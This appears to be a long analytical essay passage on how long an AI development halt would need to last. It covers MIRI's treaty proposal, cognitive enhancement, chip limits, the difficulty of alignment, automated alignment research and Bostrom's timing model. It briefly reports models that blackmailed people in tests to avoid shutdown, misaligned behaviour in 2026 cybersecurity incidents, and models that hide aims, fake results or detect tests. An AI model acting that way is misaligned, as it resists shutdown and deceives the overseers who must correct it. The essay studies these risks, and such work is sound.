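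In this example, AI turns a halt of decades into something close to Plan A. But AI would not help with evidence that only a dangerous system can provide. Similarly, a million extra astronomers in 1500 might have found Kepler's laws a century early, but they couldn't have seen Jupiter's moons without a telescope.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

Four members of MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty for the halt and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement. The two countries would need the rest of the world to join because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a deal between the two without global enforcement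 would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |

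Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit. The upper limit is below what developers were already using when the team wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about three times that limit to train. Developers could not get around the ban by training old models further, because that has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

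Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. People could keep using existing AI. Developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for these and for safety evaluations.

The treaty also bans research into methods that would make AI more generally capable. The team says such restrictions are normally a bad idea but sees no way around them. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If training a dangerous AI took 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, it would take about 190 years on 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. After ten more years of progress at the same rate, it would take just over a day. A halt that limited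 chips but not research might therefore work for a few years and fail within a decade or so.

A research ban is harder to verify than a ban on large data centres, since people can work on ideas anywhere. The team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That number could rise during a halt of decades, and existing AI might help less skilled researchers do the work.

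The team wants the halt to begin before AI can automate much of AI research. Once AI can do that, governments would have to control what people do with existing models as well as what they train, which would be far more intrusive. It was easier to call for such an early halt in November 2025, when the draft appeared, than a year later, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. The team claims only that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, and warns that further AI progress could weaken it.

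### What would end the halt

The proposal would end the halt when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date, and it describes the wait as "potentially decades". The conditions are negotiable but might include an alignment field with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious development project under international monitoring. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and to the concentration of power in whoever controls the AI.

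Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the team would rather build an agreement that can last for decades than one that runs out too soon. Leaders could end the halt early if alignment research went well. On this reasoning, the agreement allows for decades in case progress is slow, and a government could sign it while expecting to need only ten years.

The conditions for ending the halt are hard to reconcile with the book's argument. A consensus among researchers is supposed to help end the halt, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to reach a false consensus. A strong record of success wouldn't rule this out, because during a halt researchers could build that record only on AI too weak to be dangerous. The treaty would give people more time to find mistakes, but only with the same kind of evidence.

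A long halt might even leave alignment researchers with less to learn from, for the reason Lifland gives against Plan S. In the treaty's twentieth year, they would mostly be studying models from around the time the halt began, or newer ones trained within the limits. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception from them. Today's models could be just as uninformative about superintelligence.

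Some supporters of a ban reply that the most useful research doesn't need better AI. In the discussion of *AI 2040* that the AI Futures Project started, one of them says that large amounts of computing power are basically useless for the theoretical work that people at MIRI do, and will probably remain so for a few more decades. If so, a halt would barely slow alignment research. But MIRI worked on alignment theory for much of its first two decades, and its governance team says the field has made little progress so far. Very few people did that work, so it is weak evidence about what thousands could do with proper funding. Still, it suggests that governments should not expect a breakthrough just because a halt lasts thirty years.

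### What people would do with the decades

MIRI's governance team wants time for alignment research and for problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, including unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. It thinks world leaders would want years at least to deal with these other problems.

Others hope the world will improve. The commenter who wanted to destroy chip factories finds it plausible that over the next hundred years the world could make as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926. If the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development slowly and with much less fear of each other. Europe is a mixed example, though, because those years included the Second World War. A hundred-year halt would have to survive any similar crisis.

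Another commenter values delay without knowing what anyone would do with it. The commenter says any extra time makes it more likely that somebody will find a way out, and offers the arrival of aliens as one possibility. This is a coherent reason to want a halt to last as long as possible, but it can't help anyone choose between twenty years and eighty.

The most specific proposal is to use the time to produce people who are better at alignment. According to a participant in the same discussion, Yudkowsky considers work on raising adult intelligence the most important priority after a pause. This would fill the gap in his argument, because if people today would settle on the wrong theory even after three hundred years, more time isn't enough. More capable people might see the mistake without first suffering a catastrophe.

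### Smarter people and copied minds

One advocate asks what would happen if everyone's intelligence rose by three standard deviations, or 45 points on the usual IQ scale. About one person in 30,000 now scores at least four standard deviations above the average. If scores are normally distributed, about one in six would reach that level after such a rise. The number of such people worldwide would grow from about 250,000 to 1.3 billion.

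The advocate thinks we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from understanding how to land on the moon, and would leave the question of when to build superintelligence to wiser people in the future. The advocate compares humanity today to someone who is drunk or tired and so should not make an important, irreversible decision.

Kokotajlo answers that a gain of this size across the whole population is almost impossible within 30 years. He considers it very unlikely even after 60, and even if a worldwide ban had stopped AI development for a century. Governments would have to require the technology, or most people would have to go from finding it abhorrent to using it themselves. He expects that change to come only after the first enhanced children have grown up, so it would take about 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly.

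A small group of enhanced researchers could come sooner, and might be enough. Supporters disagree about how to produce such a group. One, who co-wrote a well-known proposal to edit adults' genes, now calls it very overoptimistic and says it would need big breakthroughs in editing and in getting the edits into the brain. He thinks changing or selecting genes before birth is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. Another supporter expects that approach to add at least two standard deviations, and quite possibly three to six, in the first generation.

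Those children would then have to grow up. If the technology took 20 years to develop and the children began serious research at 25, the first results would come about 45 years after the halt started. If the technology took only five years, the first results would come after about 30. Any plan that depends on enhanced children therefore needs a halt of several decades, however fast they work as adults.

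| Approach | Time before it could help with alignment |
|---|---|
| Editing the genes of adults | Unknown, since it needs major breakthroughs |
| Changing or selecting genes before birth | About 45 years if the technology takes 20 |
| Raising the whole population by 45 IQ points | At least 30 to 40 years, and probably more than 60 |
| Copying human brains into computers | 3 to 5 years after fairly powerful AI arrives, with a huge effort |

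Kokotajlo also doubts that a lack of intelligence is the problem, because many of the people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and enhanced people might race faster. The advocate replies that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the ones who raced, and that it may be possible to enhance wisdom too. Neither has any real evidence about how such people would behave. Kokotajlo thinks other changes could prepare the world just as well, such as requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it, or giving everyone access to reliable lie detectors.

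Whole brain emulation, the last approach in the table, means copying the structure of a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The copy would think like the original person but could run much faster. At 100 times normal speed, a team of copied researchers would do 50 years of thinking in six months. People might also find it easier to trust a copy of someone they know than an AI produced by training.

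Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap gives the estimate of three to five years with very low confidence. The estimate assumes a vast amount of AI labour, government powers to speed up the project, and perhaps trillions of dollars. The roadmap describes this as very hard even with a lead of one to three years.

The estimate does not apply to MIRI's halt, which would stop development before AI could provide that labour. Emulation would then depend mostly on human scientists and existing AI, and could take far longer. Plan A would provide the labour by the mid-2030s, with about five years left in the plan, so it suits brain emulation much better than the shutdown most supporters of emulation seem to want.

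### Gaining 15 to 30 years by restricting chips

One contributor to *AI 2040* from the organisation Lightcone, whose staff spent many months on the scenario, would rather restrict chips than regulate AI methods. This contributor would be happy with either a shutdown that gained more than 25 years or a version of Plan A in which governments tightly limited the supply of computing power. The contributor expects the second option to gain 15 to 30 years because AI methods would improve much more slowly.

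The figure comes without a calculation, but a simple one shows what would have to be true for it to be right. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousandfold increase in the product of computing power and the efficiency of AI methods.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.8 |
| None | 3 times | 6.3 |
| None | 1.5 times | 17 |
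| None | 1.3 times | 26 |

Freezing the supply of chips gains only three and a half years if methods keep improving at the usual rate. To gain 15 to 30 years, the shortage of chips would also have to slow that improvement to a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 a year. This could happen, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, and some methods help only in very large models. One commenter estimates that about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on scale. A delay of 15 to 30 years is plausible if that estimate is roughly right, but much too optimistic if clever people with modest computers can keep finding better methods.

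MIRI's governance team sides with the pessimists, so its proposed treaty would restrict research as well as chips. The team cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design on which current language models are based, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would shorten the 26 years in the last row of the table by about seven and a half years, perhaps with little warning.

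Restricting chips has an advantage over Plan A if the agreement fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that in *AI 2040* the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. This compute overhang would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought compares this to rebuilding a city out of dry wood while trying to keep a fire under control. Restricting chips would keep the overhang small. One of the scenario's authors accepts that the contributor's version is among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

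AI would keep improving during the years gained. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome would eventually be the same unless governments used the time to agree on a full halt or researchers became much better at alignment before the last doubling or two.

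## How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

A thirty-year halt would be far too long if today's alignment methods are nearly sufficient, but it might be too short if nobody yet knows where to begin. Researchers hold both views of alignment's difficulty and most positions in between, and this disagreement accounts for much of the gap between estimates of months and estimates of decades.

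### From nearly solved to no idea where to begin

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three cases for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic case, methods available in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people can't control an AI much more capable than themselves, so they must not build one. Anthropic did not commit to any of the three. It also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which people might have to halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

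Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a finer scale of difficulty, running from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P vs. NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks that training away faults people can easily detect is at worst a steam-engine problem. But he considers it quite possible that alignment as a whole is as hard as Apollo, and he doesn't rule out something close to P vs. NP.

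The scale ranks how hard alignment might be, not how long it would take. About seventy years of tinkering separate Thomas Savery's steam engine patent of 1698 from James Watt's of 1769, while Apollo reached the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, with some 400,000 people working on it at its peak. Neither Hubinger nor Anthropic says how long a slowdown each case would need, so the lengths below are rough inferences from the kind of work involved.

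| View of alignment | Work that remains | Slowdown implied |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods nearly suffice | Testing, and fixing visible faults | None, or a few months |
| Steam engine | Trial and error, with failures that people survive | Months to a few years |
| Apollo | A large programme of new science and engineering | Several years with much AI help, decades without it |
| P vs. NP | An idea that nobody has had yet | Decades or more, with no way to estimate the end |
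| Impossible | None that would help | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is near the optimistic end. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that simple fixes work surprisingly well. Early in 2025, most leading models would blackmail people in tests to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this sort of behaviour, and the blackmail almost disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. However, Leike says that researchers are working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do.

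Like Greenblatt, he thinks people need to align only an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, not superintelligence itself. He expects that people could still check such an AI's work, and that it could solve the problem if people eventually could have.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to automate alignment research. It aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years, according to AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview with Leike. That was a target for a company going at full speed, not an estimate of how long a slowdown should last. The four years would have ended in mid-2027. In January 2026 Leike still called the problem unsolved, though he thought the automated researcher was in sight.

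Hubinger agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. He is worried because he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. At the start of 2024 he named three ways in which training could produce a misaligned AI, and gave each a chance of causing a catastrophe:

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% |
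| Later training that brings out a misaligned character the model can imitate | 10–15% |
| Training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company | 20–25% |

He has since lowered the first figure to 1–5%. Developers have encountered the second problem, but in models that write out their bad intentions where people can read them. Developers had barely begun the third kind of training when he wrote. So the good results that encourage Leike are the weakest evidence about the problem Hubinger considers most dangerous.

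### A simple model of the time needed

The earlier example, in which AI help cut 40 years of alignment work to 11.5, follows a general formula. If AI can speed up *A* years of the work by a factor of *s* but can't speed up the other *B*, the time needed is

*T* = *A*/*s* + *B*

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors.

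If the work would take 20 years without AI, and AI can't speed up two of those years, a tenfold speed-up shrinks the other 18 years to 1.8, for a total of 3.8 years. A hundredfold speed-up brings the total to about 2.2 years, and even infinitely fast AI would need two.

| Part of the 20 years that AI can't speed up | Speed-up of 3 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.0 years | 2.5 years | 0.7 years |
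| 2 years | 8.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 10.0 years | 6.5 years | 5.2 years |

The length of the slowdown depends mostly on the total amount of work when AI gives little help, and almost entirely on *B* when it gives a lot. In the middle row, increasing the speed-up from 10 to 100 saves about 19 months, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 would save only two more. Under Greenblatt's rule, a hundredfold speed-up of AI research would speed up safety research only about sixteenfold, so the total time would be 3.1 years instead of 2.2.

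People who agree that alignment would take humans alone 20 years can still disagree about how long a slowdown should last. Someone who thinks AI can speed up all of the work by a factor of 20 will say one year, while someone who thinks AI can't help with any of the important parts will say 20 years.

The model leaves out the time needed to build the AI that provides the speed-up and to check whether it is trustworthy. It also assumes that people know which work is needed. If half of the research addressed the wrong problem, a high speed-up would only complete that half sooner.

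### What automated researchers have done so far

Some of the best evidence on how well AI can do alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public tests already exist for these faults. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI worked on ways for people to supervise models smarter than themselves.

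Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel. Each copy read the literature, proposed a method and wrote the code for it. After another AI checked the code for cheating, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the copy shared it with the others and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The copies could not train the small model to copy a more capable model's answers.

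Claude found methods that helped with all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also helped on tests Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. On all seven faults for which they submitted ideas, Claude found a method that beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average.

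The comparison favors the AI because Claude had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study therefore doesn't measure a research speed-up, though it shows that AI can do a lot of this work for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

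Another experiment was closer to what a handover would require. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its normal alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. But the two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and the difference between human researchers and a superintelligence would be far larger.

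All of this depended on having a score, which let Claude try a method, see how well it did and try something else. The hard part of alignment is what to do when no trustworthy score exists, either because nobody has anticipated the fault or because the AI is capable enough to fake a good result. In terms of the model, the study is evidence that *s* could be large for measurable work, but it provides almost no evidence about *B*.

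### What might resist acceleration

Long experiments are the most obvious reason a slowdown might need to last longer. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when AI works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Suppose each of the 150 attempts took five days instead of half an hour. Five copies of Claude working in parallel would need 30 rounds, or 150 days. More chips would shorten this only to a point, because Claude's later methods built on its earlier results. In a trial on flattery, cutting the copies off from one another's results reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23% to 17%, although that was a single run.

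Human checking may be a bigger obstacle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case even if no AI was trying to sabotage it. It focuses on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies for a strong one is such a task.

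Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain in its work will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some will also be mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer familiar only with human mistakes might not look for that.

More research doesn't necessarily help, because AI-written papers may share the same mistaken assumption. Suppose people think an AI has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case they provide no evidence about scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, and another thousand papers with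 the same assumption would leave it there. To lower it further, somebody has to test the assumption itself, and people won't necessarily notice the need for that any sooner because AI writes papers quickly.

Leike is less worried about this. He says that judging which research is worthwhile takes only a very small fraction of his field's time, so automating the engineering would still help enormously. That is probably true at first, but judgement could come to take up most of the time that remains. If it takes 5% of the time now, or one year out of 20, and AI speeds up everything else a hundredfold, the whole job would take about 1.2 years, and 84% of that would be judgement.

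Conceptual insight is the hardest of these to judge. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, 900 of which can be shared among many people. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that can run in parallel, but each takes 25 years because every step depends on the one before, so hiring more people can't bring the total below 25 years. If superintelligence was 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if that got all 900 person-years of the other research done. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes his real-life examples of such serial work, which are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry.

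Soares's example shows why using many AIs as researchers might not help much, but AIs could also think faster than people. At 30 times human speed, an AI would get through 25 years of thought in ten months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that limits on how much work researchers can do in parallel could slow or even prevent a rapid acceleration of AI research in general, but that each copy of an AI might also develop better research judgement much faster than a person could.

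If AI can come up with the necessary ideas, the 25 years belong in *A* and shrink with the rest of it. If it can't, they belong in *B*, and a slowdown has to last for most of those years. No experiment has yet shown which is true, and the required length of the slowdown differs by a factor of thirty between the two cases.

### An illustration with probabilities

With this much uncertainty, it is more useful to ask how likely a given length is to be enough. Suppose the time needed, after allowing for AI help, is somewhere between 3 months and 100 years and is equally likely to fall in any doubling. It is then as likely to be between one and two years as between 20 and 40. For a range from *a* to *b*, the chance that *t* years are enough is

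*P*(*t*) = ln(*t*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

On this assumption, there is about a 35% chance that two years are enough and about a 62% chance that ten years are. The median is five years. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the range and there is no strong reason to think every doubling is equally likely.

| Assumed range | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
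| 1 month to 10 years | 37% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months to 100 years | 12% | 35% | 62% | 80% |
| 1 year to 100 years | 0% | 15% | 50% | 74% |
| 3 months to 1,000 years | 8% | 25% | 44% | 58% |

The result depends heavily on the range. An optimist who uses the first row would conclude that two years is probably enough, but someone who uses the third would not. Extending the upper limit from 100 years to 1,000 lowers the chance that ten years is enough from 62% to 44%, even though nobody knows much about what research would look like in 2600.

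In every row, a short slowdown is worth something even to a pessimist, unless the pessimist is sure that alignment takes longer than that. Within any row, each doubling of the slowdown's length adds the same number of percentage points to the chance that it is long enough, until the length reaches the top of the range. In the second row, extending a slowdown from six months to a year adds about 12 points, and so does extending it from five years to ten. The second extension requires ten times as much additional waiting, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm from delay as well as on the difficulty of alignment.

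The illustration also shows why a slowdown might have to be extended repeatedly. Two years without success would rule out the shortest possibilities and raise the median estimate of the total time needed from five years to about 14. After ten years without success, the median would be about 32. A five-year plan could still have been reasonable when it was made, because people would only have learned later that the problem was one of the harder ones.

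### When more time does not help

All of these percentages rest on the assumption that enough time would solve the problem. That assumption fails if, as MIRI fears, some fatal faults show up only in superhuman AI. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the most pessimistic cases might look like optimistic ones until someone built a very powerful system.

Soares expects something like this and calls it the "sharp left turn". He thinks that when AI becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, and the methods that had kept it aligned will stop working.

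Hubinger describes one way that studying a weak model could fail to prepare researchers for a stronger one. A model trained on human writing can imitate many characters, including a fictional robot and a real superintelligence as the model predicts it would behave. A weak model imitates the superintelligence badly, so training favours other characters. As the model improves, training may start to favour the superintelligence, which could be misaligned and good at hiding it. Researchers who had spent 50 years on the weak model would then have been studying a different character from the one the stronger model imitates.

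If there is a 20% chance that waiting can't reveal the fatal fault, the probabilities in the table must be multiplied by 0.8. There is then a 28% chance that two years is enough and a 49% chance that ten years is. Yudkowsky and Soares would reduce the probabilities much more.

A slowdown can still be worthwhile even if waiting wouldn't reveal every fault. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 80% without a slowdown, and no amount of time could bring it below 50%. A slowdown could still reduce the risk by up to 30 percentage points, which is an enormous benefit. Faults that waiting can't reveal are a good argument against a slowdown only if they account for nearly all of the risk. In that case, people would need either another way to find them or a permanent ban.

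Hubinger suggests two ways to look for them early. One is to build faulty models on purpose, as in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains. The other is interpretability, which means looking inside the model. A more capable AI will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not necessarily at not thinking about the deception, so interpretability could keep working after behavioural tests had failed.

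These methods only partly answer the objection. Researchers can build only the faults they have imagined, and they don't yet know whether interpretability will work on an AI that thinks in concepts people don't have. A more optimistic reply, from the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, is that today's AI already provides evidence about the hard part, because very capable models have not turned out to pursue a single goal ruthlessly. That is some evidence, but Hubinger's main worry is about a kind of training that could change how models turn out.

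The objection does affect how people should use a slowdown. Experiments on weak systems may stop turning up new problems after a few years. Theory about how training shapes an AI's goals could reveal faults that no experiment on a weak system would show, and might keep making progress for decades. A long halt is therefore much easier to justify if a large part of the effort goes into theory and interpretability.

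### What should change an estimate

A result should change an estimate of how hard alignment is only if optimists and pessimists gave that result different odds. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely, and a new model does well on a public honesty test. If optimists had given this a 95% chance and pessimists 90%, the probability that the optimists are right rises only from 50% to 51%. If optimists had given it 80% and pessimists 20%, that probability rises to 80%. Most good news about current models is weak evidence, because even people who expect a catastrophe expect weak AI to behave well most of the time.

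Failures that surprise the developer are more informative. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. This happened in what was supposed to be the easy period, while people can still read what the models write. The failure is a reason to lengthen estimates of how long a slowdown must last, mainly because it suggests that checking models takes more work than developers thought. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, which is a weaker reason to shorten them. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but those tests won't necessarily catch other unexpected failures.

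An estimate should also get longer if a fix that works on one generation of AI fails on the next, or if training AI on long real-world projects produces models that hide their aims. It should get longer if models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, since every earlier good result would then be weaker evidence of alignment. Leike's experience with this problem is mildly encouraging. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removing it produced a model that was less aware of them and better aligned.

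The most useful good news would be about judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI the notes from a research project that finished after the AI's training data ends, and seeing whether it continues the work as well as the researchers did. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a large collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. If the second team found nearly all the errors, including the sort that experts usually miss, human checking would be a smaller obstacle than it now appears, and the estimated length of the slowdown might fall by several years. A theory that correctly predicted, before training, how the next few generations of AI would behave would justify an even larger reduction, especially if it predicted a failure that nobody had seen before.

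## A model of when waiting costs more than it saves

Even if regulators knew exactly how quickly safety research was lowering the risk of catastrophe, they would still have to decide when to stop waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a trustworthy superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these deaths against the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI risk. In the new working paper, he takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for another paper. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although he accepts that the real process may be gradual.

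He compares launching a superintelligence to having risky heart surgery rather than playing Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation can't die on the operating table but will probably die of the disease. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die before the operation.

### The 97% threshold

The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

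If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. At exactly 97%, the remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. Everybody would still die that day in 97 cases out of 100, and the average is higher only because people would live so long in the other three.

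The general formula also allows for the quality of life. If *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after, launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>)

The threshold would rise to 98.6% if life after the launch were twice as good, and fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving them.

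Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and in the discussion below it he says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. The threshold assumes that the only alternative is never launching. A patient who preferred an operation with a 97% risk to no operation should still wait a month for a surgeon who could cut the risk to 50%.

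### Waiting for safer AI

The next model adds that possibility. People choose a launch date *t* years away, and until then safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. A fall of 10% a year takes a 20% risk to 18% after one year, not to 10%. Meanwhile people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years. If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous rate *r*, expected life is

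*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the years after it, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Bostrom finds the launch date that makes the total as large as possible:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
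|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 16.9 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where the original has 14.3. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula also gives 31.4.

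Most of the waits are under ten years. Longer ones appear only when the risk starts at 80% or more and falls by no more than 10% a year. In the column for a 50% risk, speeding up safety research from 10% to 90% a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 1.7, as expected, but slowing it to 1% oddly reduces the wait to zero.

### A simple stopping rule

A simpler version of the model, offered here only as an illustration, explains this. Suppose people care only about the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch. If *m* is yearly mortality and *p* is the current risk of catastrophe, that chance is

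*S*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup>(1 − *p*)

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk of catastrophe at a rate of *rp* a year. It also costs the lives of people who would have survived a launch, at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*) a year. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the cost, so people should launch when the two are equal:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/*r*

Bostrom's own formula reduces to this if nobody dies after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% and mortality of 2.5% a year, the rule gives these waits:

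| Risk halves every | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving wait and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 1.8% | 94% |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 3.5% | 91% |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 6.7% | 86% |
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 15.3% | 81% |
| 10 years | None | 20% | 80% |

If the risk halves every ten years, one year of waiting lowers it from 20% to about 18.7%, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of 2 points. Later years would be worse, because the risk falls by fewer points as it gets smaller. With these numbers, waiting helps only if the risk halves in less than about seven years.

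When the risk halves every six months, the wait is short because research soon removes most of the danger. The wait is longest, about 3.2 years, at an intermediate pace, when the risk halves roughly every two and a half years.

So someone who believes that alignment research is slow may have a reason to launch sooner. MIRI holds a similar belief but wants a halt of decades, partly because it thinks the risk is far above 20% and partly because it would not trade humanity's survival for longer lives for people alive today.

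The rule also depends heavily on the death rate. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the population, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are not close to death. Over ten years, 22% of people alive today would die at his rate, compared with about 8% at the current rate.

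With a death rate of 0.76%, the best wait rises from 3.1 to about 6.4 years if the risk halves every 2 years, from 1.9 to 9.7 if it halves every 5, and from 0 to 10.2 if it halves every 10. These waits would be somewhat shorter in practice because today's population will age. Even so, when the risk halves every 10 years, using a more realistic death rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting most of a decade, under the same assumptions about ethics and the difficulty of alignment.

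### Discounting, better lives and extra years

Bostrom then makes three changes to the way the model values life, each added to the one before.

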